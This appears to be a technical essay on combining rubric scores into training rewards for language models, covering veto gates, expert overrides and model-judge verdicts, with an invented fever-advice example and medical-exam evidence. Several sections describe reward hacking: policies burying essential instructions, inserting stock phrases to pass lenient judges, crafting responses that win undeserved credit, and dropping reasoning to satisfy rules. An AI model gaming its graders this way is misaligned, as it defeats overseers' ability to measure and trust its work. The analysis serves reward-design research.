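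The writing results are hard to reconcile with either diagnosis. The writing rubrics contain 27 to 32 positive criteria per prompt, and the reward is the usual sum, so writing has the conditions that each side blames for the collapse in medicine. Yet appropriateness rose by 16.0 points, and the two rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in only 0.0% and 1.4% of decided pairs. With ProRubric, appropriateness rose by 24.3 points. Its developers leave the cause open. They suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text while medical policies append it, but in their follow-up test the position of added material made little difference. Perhaps a small model's short story usually improves as it gets fuller, whereas a parent with a feverish baby needs one instruction and can miss it among twenty others.

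## Do veto gates protect what the expert will not trade away?

The expert in the fever example does not accept advice on fluids as compensation for a missing instruction to go for urgent care. A veto gate builds that refusal into the score. Somebody marks certain criteria as essential, and the rule multiplies the rubric total by 1 if a response meets all of them and by 0 if it fails any:

$$\text{final score} = g \times \text{rubric total}, \qquad g = \prod_{i \in E} c_i$$

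$E$ is the set of essential criteria, and each $c_i$ is the 1 or 0 that enters the rubric total. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product for the vetoes it adds during training, and cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier veto-style reward.

If urgent care is the only essential criterion, A drops from 0.5 to 0, B stays at 0.5 and C stays at 1.0. The gate breaks the tie between A and B, and no amount of extra advice on thermometers can raise A's score. C still comes first because it contains the instruction. With these scores as rewards, the advantages are +1.22 for C, 0 for B and −1.22 for A. Training now discourages A, but it does not encourage B and still encourages C.

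### How one such gate works

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model that answers questions about images. Each rubric has about three criteria, each with a label (essential or additional) and a separate weight from 1 to 3. When a criterion requires a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts that value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge scores each of the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1.

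The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, multiplied by two gates. The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. The format gate is 0 if the response gets stuck in a repetition loop or mixes languages. A response that exceeds the length limit also receives no reward.

An answer that partly meets one essential criterion therefore loses only some of that criterion's points, but one that partly meets two gets zero. If a judge gave C's buried instruction 0.5, and no other criterion were essential, C would pass the gate with a total of 0.75 and still beat B. If the warning signs were also essential, and the judge gave those 0.5 too, C would get zero.

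Yu and colleagues rescale the scores within each group of responses before they apply the gate, because some scores bunch together. For example, a transcription with one mistake and a transcription with ten can both score above 0.9. If every response in the group reaches the pass threshold on a criterion, the rescaling spreads their scores between 0.5 and 1, and only the best gets 1. So if a group's scores on two essential criteria run from 0.90 to 0.98, a response that scores 0.97 on both is treated as only partly meeting each, and it earns nothing. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no criteria, but for graded ones the gate compares a response with the others in its group and not with a standard set by an expert.

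### Which failures trigger the veto

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also works with images, instead attaches the veto to pitfalls, such as common hallucinations or reasoning traps. Its rubrics label each criterion as essential, important, optional or pitfall. A response that misses an essential criterion loses only that criterion's share of the points, but a pitfall cancels both the rubric credit and the credit for the final answer.

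A veto on pitfalls would not catch response A, which leaves out the urgent instruction but commits no error that a pitfall could describe, since it never tells the parent to wait. A pitfall against burying the instruction would catch C, much as one of ProRubric's failure clauses does, but would leave A and B tied at 0.5. Ranking B first requires both a gate on the instruction and a veto on burying it.

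In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) confine the veto to one part of the score. They train agents that use software tools and grade each run from −1 to 1 on four dimensions: the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the safety of the reply and its helpfulness. If the agent violates a strict criterion, only the dimension containing that criterion gets a penalty score.

How much this protects depends on the weights. If an agent receives a penalty of −1 for breaking a strict rule on tools and perfect scores on every other dimension, its final score is 0 on a harmful request, where the tool dimension carries half of the weight, and 0.78 on a harmless request, where helpfulness carries two thirds. Confining the veto to one dimension preserves information about what the agent did well, but it also lets high scores on other dimensions offset the violation.

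*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* goes further and ties each criterion to its own prerequisites. If the urgent instruction is a prerequisite of the advice on fluids, an answer without the instruction loses credit for fluids but keeps whatever does not depend on it. The adjusted score $a_i$ of criterion *i* works out as

$$a_i = p_i \times \prod_{j} \bigl[1 - (1 - \lambda_{ji})(1 - a_j)\bigr]$$

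where $p_i$ is the judge's score, the product runs over the prerequisites *j* of criterion *i*, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives when prerequisite *j* fails. That share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the criterion applies only under some condition. A penalty for leaving out medical caveats, for example, should apply mainly to responses that give clinical advice, so a gate can also spare a response a penalty it does not deserve. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 for prerequisites with yes-or-no scores gives a hard gate, and setting it to 1 everywhere gives back the plain sum.

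The table applies these ideas to the fever responses. Its second-to-last row multiplies the whole total by 0.2, the factor used for the strong prerequisites.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Veto if the urgent instruction is missing | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Veto if the urgent instruction is buried | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both vetoes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Urgent instruction as a strong prerequisite of the rest | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
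| Both vetoes, multiplying by 0.2 instead of 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expert's holistic verdict | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Applying both hard vetoes puts B first but ties C with A, although a patient parent can find the instruction in C but not in A. Multiplying by 0.2 instead of zero restores the expert's full order. It also brings the advantages close to those from the expert's verdict, at +1.37 for B, −0.39 for C and −0.98 for A. The case is invented, so it isn't evidence for 0.2 in particular, but it illustrates how a score of zero erases the difference between C and A.

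### Training with and without gates

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* tested whether that loss matters. It trained the same model with the same rubrics and judge and changed only how the criterion scores combine. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three runs:

| Rule used in training | Medicine | Writing | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
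| Hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Soft gates | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates in all three fields, and the order was the same for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Soft gates also depend on which criteria are linked. When the researchers linked the criteria at random, soft gates scored 55.8 in medicine, slightly below the plain sum.

The paper's explanation is that hard gates discard valid credit when the criterion scores are noisy. In its measurements, when one of a criterion's prerequisites had passed, the criterion kept 19% of its credit under hard gates and 27% under soft gates. On a smaller set of cases labelled by people, the figures were 23% and 65%. Noise in the prerequisite that passed cannot fully explain these losses, because about 30% of the dependent criteria have more than one prerequisite, and a prerequisite may have prerequisites of its own,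 so a failure elsewhere can cancel the credit.

The experiment therefore tests many gates at once. The medical rubrics contain 11.5 criteria on average and almost as many links between them. A single gate on the instruction to seek urgent care might do much better than eleven linked gates. The medical scores are also rubric scores. Human raters preferred the soft-gated answers to those trained on the sum in 72.9% of decided pairs, but they too were assessing how well the answers fitted the rubric. Neither measure tests whether a gate produces better decisions for a patient.

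A simpler fix achieved part of the same gain. The researchers wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it and went back to the plain sum. In the fever rubric, the fluids item would become "explains fluids, and also sends the parent for urgent care now". Across both models and all three fields, this fix raised the average from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for soft gates.

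The other designs offer no such comparison. Yu and colleagues' system beat training on the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the judge works and what it checks, and they report no run without the content gate. The ablation in Tian and colleagues' main results compares ways of distributing rubric credit over the text. Loye and colleagues removed whole dimensions rather than just the strict criteria within them. These gains are therefore weak evidence that the vetoes themselves help.

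### A wrong veto costs the whole score

Examiners face the same choice between rules. Under a compensatory rule, the marks from all parts add up. Under a conjunctive rule, a candidate must pass every named part. A critical-fail item fails the candidate by itself, as cardinal errors did in the Polish public-procurement exam that Nagl describes.

A critical-fail rule keeps out a fluent candidate who makes a disqualifying mistake. Its drawback is that the result can depend on one decision by one examiner, whereas a total combines many small decisions whose errors partly cancel. In Nagl's review, law professors' average grade was far more reliable than a single professor's. They were grading whole essays, and a narrow question, such as whether a candidate cited a repealed statute, should be easier to settle. But relying on one examiner is still a risk for any critical-fail item that calls for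 judgment.

The errors also accumulate with the number of gates. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 3% of the time, independently, a response that meets all five gets through with probability 0.97⁵, or 0.86. About 14% of good answers therefore score zero. With ten essential criteria, the share is 26%. Under a plain sum, the same error rate would lower a good answer's score by only 3% on average.

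An assumed 3% error rate is not pessimistic. Yu and colleagues trained a judge specifically for the task, and it matched the consensus of several frontier models on 95.0% of criteria. It got every criterion right in 87.3% of responses, so about one in eight contained at least one error. Some errors were on additional criteria, and some gave too much credit, so wrong vetoes must affect a smaller share of responses than that. Physicians often disagree about HealthBench criteria too, and a gate on a contested criterion would pass or veto a response depending on which physician the judge had learned to imitate.

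Gates are safer where a program can do the checking. A program can check most of the criteria that Loye and colleagues use, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool or moved more money than permitted. They need a model only to judge whether the agent refused a request. Medical advice allows fewer such checks, but a model could extract how soon the response tells the parent to have the baby seen, and a program could reject any answer other than "now".

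A gate magnifies the mistakes of a strict judge but doesn't protect against those of a lenient one. If a judge wrongly credits A with the urgent instruction, it sets the gate to 1 and A gets the full 1.0, as it would under the plain sum. Weak judges mostly err on the lenient side.

### When no response passes, and when all of them do

In training, the effect of a gate depends on how often the policy already passes it. Let $p$ be the probability that a response gives the urgent instruction, and let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the probabilities for thermometer, fluids and warning signs. If these are independent, the expected score is

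$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = p \times \frac{5 + 2q_1 + 2q_2 + q_3}{10}.$$

For a policy that meets each of the lesser criteria 80% of the time, raising $p$ by ten percentage points adds 0.09 to the expected score with the gate, compared with 0.05 under the plain sum. Raising the probability of the fluids advice by ten points adds $0.02p$, which is 0.002 when $p$ is 0.1. With the gate, improving on the essential item therefore raises the score far more than improving on any other item, as the expert would want.

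However, a policy that almost never passes the gates may not learn to pass them. If each response has a 5% chance of passing, 44% of groups of 16 have no passing response. Every response in those groups scores zero, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from, although the plain sum would have separated the better failures from the worse ones. The problem grows quickly as gates are added. If there are five essential criteria and the policy meets each half the time, a response has a 3% chance of meeting all five, and about 60% of groups have no passing response.

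GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if exactly one of the 16 responses passes, its advantage is 3.87 whatever its rubric total. A response that barely clears the gate with a total of 0.5 gets the same advantage as a perfect one, and so does a response that passed only because the judge made a mistake.

Loye and colleagues report a case that may reflect this lack of gradation. One of their baselines rewards the agent only with a product of yes-or-no checks, such as whether it finished, used only safe tools and refused a harmful request. Training on this product lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score from 52.7% to 24.2%, while training on their graded rubric lowered it to 15.9%. The product left GLM-4.7-Flash unable to use tools properly, and two more runs with different random seeds also failed. The graded rubric did not cause a collapse, but it also checks more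 things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying the checks.

The opposite problem arises later, once the policy gives the urgent instruction nearly every time. Then $p$ is close to 1, and ten more percentage points on fluids again add 0.02, as they did under the plain sum. The gate no longer affects which responses the policy favours, so training rewards additional material just as before, which is how answers like C arise. Yu and colleagues focus on cases where their gate still matters by keeping only prompts on which at least one of eight trial responses got no credit for an essential criterion. This removed about three quarters of the prompts in one of their three datasets. The filter keeps prompts on which all eight responses fail, so it does not prevent empty groups.

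### Token compliance

A gate increases the penalty for failing the essential criterion, so it also increases the reward for appearing to meet it. The easiest way to pass may be to include a stock sentence such as "Seek urgent medical care if you are concerned", which leaves the decision to the parent. The expert would probably not accept this as an instruction to go now, but a lenient judge might.

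Fan and Yoon call such credit "vacuous", meaning that it persists when the response lacks the content the criterion requires. Their deletion test did not involve gates, but if a judge were as lenient with an essential criterion as GPT-4o-mini was in that test, most responses that lacked the instruction would pass the gate.

Yu and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by writing responses designed to win undeserved credit. One response answered a question about which part of a coal-fired power plant makes steam. It described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. A judge gave it full credit because the description fitted. When a model had to extract the name instead, it found none, and the program awarded zero.

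Across all the adversarial responses, their judge gave undeserved credit 21.2% of the time without the program and 18.0% with it. On ordinary responses, it was about 95% accurate either way. Testing a judge only on ordinary answers would therefore miss most of the problem, and training will reinforce whichever evasion the policy happens to find. Extraction helps, but 18% is still high for a decision that controls the entire reward.

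Real compliance can also be a problem if the policy carries it over to other prompts. The rubric is not part of the policy's input, so the policy has to infer from the prompt when urgent care is essential. Telling everyone to go to hospital always passes the gate where there is one, and loses no points where the rubric has no criterion against needless referrals. A policy that learned to do this would give the parent of a ten-year-old with a mild cold the same instruction as the parent of the feverish baby.

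A model can also evade vetoes on faults by saying less, since a response with less content has fewer places for a fault. Loye and colleagues deduct 0.6 when the agent leaves its reasoning empty, because they expect a policy to drop the reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety rules. A rubric with many pitfall criteria and no essential ones could similarly favour short, noncommittal answers.

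### Who decides what is essential?

Everything so far assumes that the list of essential criteria reflects what the expert will not trade away, but a language model often writes that list. Gunjal and colleagues instruct their model to mark a criterion as essential if it concerns a critical fact or safety check whose "omission invalidates the response". Their weights do not enforce this definition, because two important criteria at 0.7 each outweigh one essential criterion at 1.0. A veto gate would enforce it by rejecting any response that fails an essential criterion, regardless of its other scores.

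The same instructions also call for an essential criterion whenever the answer needs a clear conclusion. That is reasonable if the label only adds weight. If the label acts as a gate, a careful medical answer would score zero when the judge failed to recognise the form in which it stated its conclusion. Anyone adding gates to an existing rubric should therefore review the labels first, since the writer may have used "essential" for emphasis.

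Yu and colleagues have several frontier models propose criteria independently and keep those that the majority propose. Where they have a trustworthy reference answer, they also require it to meet every essential criterion, and they treat any failure as an error in the rubric. This sensible test would work for the fever rubric, with the expert's favourite, B, as the reference. If a cautious writer marks the warning signs as essential alongside urgent care, B scores 0 and C scores 1.0, so the gate rejects the answer it should protect. Each additional gate may seem prudent by itself, and only testing it on answers the expert likes shows whether it rejects good ones.

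That trial detects gates that should not be there, but missing gates are harder to detect. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, two annotators checked 180 links between criteria and found 91.7% of them valid, but the audit did not count links that the model had failed to draw. When people revised model-written rubrics for Loye and colleagues, the rubrics generally became stricter, mostly because the originals had been too permissive or too vague. A check against a good answer would not have revealed these faults. A missing veto shows up only when a bad answer gets a high score, as C did, and an untrained policy may not have produced such an answer yet.

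## Should a human expert be able to overrule the score?

A gate stops only the faults that its writers foresaw. An expert who reads the whole answer can catch others, and an override makes the expert's verdict final. In the fever example, a full override gives B 0.9, C 0.4 and A 0.2. This ranking is necessarily the expert's own, so it is exactly as reliable as that one expert.

Evidence on how reliably experts overrule scores is mixed. Studies of clinical exams give some support to examiners who depart from a checklist, but studies comparing professionals' predictions with those of formulas mostly find that the professionals should not override the formula.

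### Two grades for one performance

Medical schools test practical skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Students rotate through timed stations, often with an actor as the patient. At each station, an examiner typically fills in a checklist and gives a global grade for the whole performance, so the student receives both a rubric score and a holistic verdict.

In *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, Khan and Khan (2025) compared checklist scores with examiners' global ratings for 93 students at a Saudi college who took two exams of ten stations each. R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, ranged from 0.35 at one station to 0.87 at another. Their abstract links weak agreement to history-taking, but in their table the 0.35 comes from a physical examination station with an average score of 98%, and one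 history-taking station reached 0.85. When nearly everyone gets full marks, scores vary little, so R² can be low even if examiners agreed with the checklist.

Averages can mislead too. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 students in a Rwandan exit exam averaged 84.3% on the checklist and 94.3% on the global rating. Much of the gap probably comes from the scale rather than from generous examiners. The global rating had three levels, which counted as 100% for a pass, 60% for borderline and 20% for a fail, so a student who only just passed got full marks.

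In the same exam, the students' overall scores on the two measures correlated at 0.92, while the correlations at single stations ran from 0.28 to 0.87. Totals over 15 stations hide most of the individual conflicts. Examiners failed a student at a station six times, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that the checklist failed nobody. (That is surprising, because checklist scores at one station averaged 76.0% with a standard deviation of 13.6, and the pass mark was 64.4%.)

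Correlations also don't show how many students would pass by one measure and fail by the other. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, counted them at a British medical school. At one station with 230 students, 26 reached the checklist pass mark but got a borderline grade from the examiner, and nine got a clear pass from the examiner but failed the checklist. Only those nine, or 4% of the students, passed by one measure and failed by the other. At another station the imbalance was reversed, as 25 students got a clear pass from the examiner but failed the checklist, and only eight reached the checklist pass mark without a clear pass from the examiner.

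Over four years, between 15% and 20% of the school's stations had a substantial mismatch, a lopsided split between passes and fails among borderline students, or both. These counts depend on the pass mark, which the school derived from the global grades by borderline regression. Pell and colleagues suggest that examiners often withhold a clear pass because of something the checklist leaves out, such as unsafe practice or unprofessional behaviour. They also warn about "bestowed credit", in which examiners reward or penalise things outside the marking scheme. Both descriptions can fit the same act, and the counts alone don't show whether a departure from the checklist was justified.

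### What a checklist misses

A common argument for the global grade is that a checklist that rewards thoroughness can give the better clinician a lower score, because a novice asks every question on the list while an experienced clinician asks only the ones that matter. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made this claim famous in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, but their study used only two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh tested it again with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years, over 27 stations. Only one station showed rating scale scores rising with training while checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations, so checklists evidently do not miss expertise as a general rule.

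They can still miss the one thing that matters in a case. In *Managing very small scale objective structured clinical examinations* (Gray, Darling-Pomranz and colleagues, 2023), two examiners watched each of 19 physician associate students. One used a checklist with a pass mark experts had set in advance. The other used a few broad headings and decided whether the student could perform the skill safely. At one station, the student took a phone call from a patient with a possible heart attack, who needed to be told to call an ambulance. Very few students said this, but several covered most of the other items and passed the checklist. Seven students failed on the checklist, and 13 failed on the safety judgement. The students who passed the checklist without mentioning an ambulance gave much the same answer as response A, and the holistic verdict is clearly the one to trust.

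Both measures looked worse at the other stations. Over nine stations, the checklist failed students 72 times and the safety judgment failed them 33 times, but only 20 of those fails coincided. At one station, the checklist failed 17 of the 19 students and the second examiner failed none. Gray and colleagues attributed most of the odd results to high pass marks or differences between examiners. The question examiners were asked also mattered. One examiner was uncomfortable calling a student "safe" if the student had not excluded warning signs, but might have given the same student a borderline grade or even a pass on the old scale. Anyone who lets experts overrule a score should therefore specify what the experts are judging.

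Khan and Khan recommend a limited override for stations where the two measures agree weakly. The checklist is the main basis for the decision, and the global rating settles borderline cases. In the fever example, with 0.5 as the borderline, this would replace A's total with 0.2 and B's with 0.9, but leave C's at 1.0 because a full score is not borderline. This limit protects high scorers from an examiner's whims, but it also preserves high totals for answers that bury the main point.

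An outside measure would help decide which grade to trust more. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* used a knowledge test, which most of the 144 trainees took. Test scores correlated at 0.27 with the global rating and 0.14 with the checklist, while the two grades correlated with each other at only 0.19. This slightly favours the global rating, but the difference could be due to chance, and a knowledge test is a poor measure of how well trainees treat patients.

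### How far to trust one examiner

Holistic grading can be about as consistent as checklist grading. In simulation-based tests of health professionals, the average reliability between raters was 0.78 for global ratings and 0.81 for checklists.

The largest set of exam data gives more mixed results. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022) analysed 313,593 encounters from the British exam for international medical graduates who want to work in the National Health Service. In each encounter, one examiner gave a global grade from 0 to 3 and scored three domains, such as clinical management, for a total from 0 to 12. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure came from each source.

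| Source of variation | Global grade | Domain total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's general ability | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| Examiner's strictness | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Station's difficulty | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Particular exam | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Unexplained | 75.9% | 66.5% |

A strict examiner affects the global grade less than the domain total, which is a point in favour of holistic judgment. But the global grade has more unexplained variation, perhaps partly because it has only four levels. Over an 18-station exam, its reliability was 0.69, compared with 0.75 for the domain total.

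Noisy grades are less of a problem in an exam, where a candidate usually meets 18 examiners, than in an override, which relies on one. The figures exaggerate the problem for a single answer, since the unexplained part includes real differences in how well a candidate handles different cases. Even so, a conflict between score and grade may come from the examiner rather than the work. *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* reports that examiners who give the same global grade still give quite different station scores. After allowing for the grade, examiners' general strictness accounted for 34% of the variation in scores, and differences in how widely they spaced their scores between grades accounted for another 7%.

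In the fever example, suppose the expert's verdicts of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 are the averages a large group of experts would give, and a single expert's verdict on each answer varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single expert will put C above B about 1% of the time and A above C about 17% of the time. An override by one expert is therefore reliable for picking the best of the three answers, but much less so for ordering the other two.

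### Professionals against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for the score in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcome, such as success in training. The rule did at least as well in nearly all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The professionals' experience made no clear difference, and they did worse relative to the mechanical predictions when the evidence included an interview.

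Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then overrule the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most predictions, but in this case the broken leg decides the outcome.

The difficulty is that professionals tend to see broken legs where there are none. A simple model explains why this is so costly. Suppose the score is right in ordinary cases and wrong in exceptional ones, and that an override always reverses it. Let $\pi$ be the share of exceptional cases, $h$ the share of these that the expert recognises, and $f$ the share of ordinary cases that the expert mistakes for exceptions. Overrides improve accuracy only if

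$$\pi h > (1 - \pi) f.$$

If 2% of cases are exceptional, and an expert recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of ordinary cases for exceptions, the expert will make 18 correct overrides and 49 mistaken ones in 1,000 cases. The overrides make the predictions worse overall, even though the expert catches most exceptions and has a low false alarm rate.

Many probation and prison services score people with a risk tool and then let staff change the result, which provides a field test of overrides. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) adds up 43 items covering criminal history, employment, drug use and similar matters, and assigns one of five risk levels. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied more than 26,000 offenders in Ontario, about 1,900 of whom had committed sexual offences. The risk levels predicted reoffending less well after staff had overridden some of them.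 Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018) also found that overrides reduced the tool's accuracy in Quebec.

These results are stronger evidence against the overrides as predictions than as decisions. An officer may raise a sexual offender's risk level because of the harm another offence would do, whereas predictive accuracy depends on whether one occurs. Closer supervision might also prevent the offence the officer feared, which would make the override look like a mistake.

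### Why the two literatures disagree

Researchers in Ontario could eventually find out who had reoffended, but there is no similar way to check whether an answer to a worried parent deserved 0.4. The rubric records what some experts thought a good answer should contain, and the holistic verdict is an expert's opinion of this particular answer. When the two conflict, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong.

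Much of a statistical formula's advantage over experts comes from treating like cases alike, and a rubric has the same advantage whenever its judge applies it consistently. This is true even though a committee or a language model makes up the rubric's weights, while a statistical formula takes its weights from past outcomes. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even formulas with equal weights often predicted better than experts.

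But the expert's authority over the standard does not make every verdict correct, since other experts may read the same answer differently. The verdict is also partly a prediction. The fever expert marks C down because they think a parent may miss the instruction in the last paragraph. Somebody could give C to fifty parents and ask what they would do next. If nearly all of them said they would leave for the hospital at once, the expert would have good reason to raise the score.

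Meehl's argument also depends on broken-leg exceptions being rare, and a rubric with gaps can make them common. If 30% of cases are exceptions, the same expert as before would make 270 correct overrides and 35 mistaken ones in 1,000 cases. Training makes answers that exploit the rubric's gaps more frequent. After such training, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, judging without the rubric, reversed its choice on most medical prompts. The panel's instructions penalized long answers, so the reversals may overstate the share of exceptions, but that share is still likely to be far above 2%. An expert who should rarely overrule the scores before training may be right to overrule many of them after a few hundred updates.

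### When an override is defensible

The inequality suggests that an override policy should require experts to keep false alarms low without missing the real exceptions, and someone has to be able to check whether they do.

Requiring a written reason helps with false alarms if another person can check it. "The instruction to go to hospital comes in the last paragraph of a very long answer" is a checkable reason for lowering C. Nobody else can check "Doesn't feel right", but the feeling may be sound, so the expert should get a chance to work out what caused it. A drawback of the requirement is that experts sometimes recognise a poor answer before they can explain what is wrong with it. The written reason may also not be the real one. The lecturers whom Bloxham and colleagues recorded often used the criteria to justify a grade they had already reached, and experts could do the same with written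 reasons.

The reason should also be a fact that the rubric leaves out, as the broken leg was for the equation. C's buried instruction qualifies because no criterion covers placement. A's missing instruction does not, because A has already lost half of the marks for it. The expert's objection there is to the weights, and it applies equally to every answer without the instruction. A gate would apply to all of them, whereas an expert who corrects only the answers they happen to read would give one 0.2 and leave an identical one at 0.5.

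Following this strictly can put the answers in the wrong order. If the expert may override C but not A or B, the scores are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. C, which mentions urgent care at the end, now ranks below A, which never mentions it. As rewards, these scores give advantages of +0.71 for A and B and −1.41 for C, so training would encourage A. The expert's 0.4 was fair to C but used a harsher scale than the rubric's. When scores serve to rank answers, the expert should look at the whole group before changing one of them, or a general rule should deal with the other faults first. With a veto for a missing urgent instruction, the same override leaves B at 0.5, C at 0.4 and A at 0, which is the order the expert wanted.

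A log of overrides can reveal a problem even before anyone knows which ones were right. The expert who sees exceptions in 5% of ordinary cases overrides 6.7% of the scores in total. If careful rereading finds real exceptions in only 2%, that rate is already too high. The log should also record the direction of each change. Pell and colleagues offer a measure for the similar problem of one-sided mismatches:

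$$PM = \frac{(b - c)^2}{M \times N}$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of mismatches in each direction, $N$ is the number of students, and $M$ is the share of mismatches that the exam's organisers consider tolerable. Pell and colleagues suggest 10% for $M$ and recommend investigating a station when the result is 4 or more. The station with 26 mismatches one way and nine the other scores 12.6. For overrides, $b$ and $c$ could be the numbers of scores that an expert raised and lowered. The measure doesn't detect an expert who is careless in both directions, since 20 increases and 20 decreases give zero. It can therefore supplement the overall rate but not replace it.

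Only a later review can show which overrides were right. Other experts would need to read a random sample of the overridden answers mixed with answers that kept their scores, without knowing which are which. A review limited to overridden answers would miss those that the first expert should have overridden but didn't. If an outcome is known, such as what parents did after reading an answer, it should count for more than another expert's opinion.

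Some evidence suggests that review and feedback make examiners more consistent. In *Going beyond hawks and doves*, Homer (2025) compared pairs of examiners who worked at the same station in parallel, on more than 10,000 occasions between 2016 and 2024. He fitted a line relating domain scores to global grades for each examiner, and used the area between the two lines to measure how differently the pair marked. At one station, candidates with the same global grade scored about two points out of 12 more with one examiner than with the other. The organisers removed that station from the results and sent both examiners the plot.

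The typical gap between examiners shrank over the period (the correlation with the exam date was −0.24). Over the same years the organisers improved training, feedback, annual appraisals and the calibration of examiners on the morning of the exam, so nobody can say which change helped. Homer also found that one of the largest gaps in the data came from a station where nothing was wrong with the marking. The gap was large because only one of 61 candidates had passed, so the lines extended far beyond the actual scores. Reviewers can likewise use a log to find an expert who deserves a closer look, but someone still has to read the answers to see whether the marking was wrong.

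### How many answers would the expert have to read?

All this is feasible for an exam or a one-off evaluation with a few hundred answers. But in training, the policy learns from every reward, including rewards for answers no expert has read.

Suppose the policy keeps producing groups like A, B and C, and an expert overrides all three scores in a randomly chosen share $s$ of the groups. In the remaining groups, the rubric total decides. C's advantage is +1.41 under the rubric total and −0.34 under the expert's verdicts, so on average it is

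$$1.41 \times (1 - s) - 0.34 \times s.$$

This stays positive until $s$ reaches about 0.81, so training would keep making answers like C more likely unless the expert reviewed about four in five groups. B's average advantage exceeds C's once the expert reviews a little more than half of the groups. For Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset, reviewing four fifths of the groups would mean reading about 256,000 answers in one pass through the data.

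A policy can exploit this arrangement without fooling the expert, because the answers the expert never reads provide enough reward for burying the instruction. Reviewing 1% of the groups at random would lower C's average advantage only from 1.41 to 1.40, no matter how good the expert's judgment was or how carefully the reviewers checked it.

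## What happens when a model's overall verdict overrules the rubric or is averaged with it?

A model can read every response in a training run. If it graded exactly as the expert does, no answer like C would be rewarded without being read. But the policy then trains against the model's verdicts, and it will learn to write whatever the model scores highly, whether or not the expert would.

Some developers replace the rubric total with the model's single overall score, and others average the two.

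### One score with the rubric in view

Besides the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the question, the response and the whole rubric with its weights, then returns one rating from 1 to 10. The researchers rescale this rating to between 0 and 1. No formula ties it to the criteria, so the judge can treat one failure as decisive and another as minor.

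They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The scores are percentages.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Weighted sum, o3-mini's rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 |
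| One score with o3-mini's rubrics in view | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Weighted sum, GPT-4o's rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| One score with GPT-4o's rubrics in view | 31.9 | 36.6 |

When the judge could see the rubric, its single score beat the weighted sum in every pairing. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria of each prompt better than fixed weights do. Scale AI, where they did the work, goes further in its own account and recommends trusting a capable judge over a simple formula for complex tasks. It highlights a 28% improvement on HealthBench, but that is over the judge without a rubric. The improvement over the weighted sum is 7% with GPT-4o's rubrics and 21% with o3-mini's. The science results are less certain because repeated evaluations had a standard deviation of up to five points.

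These results give little support to a judge that ignores the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues compared four judges, and training scores were higher with each one when it saw the rubric, though the gain ranged from 4.7 points with Qwen-7B to 0.1 with Qwen-14B. But HealthBench also grades by rubric, so a model that had learned to write like C could do well on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested for that problem and found that a single score for the whole checklist left appropriateness far below the untrained model's.

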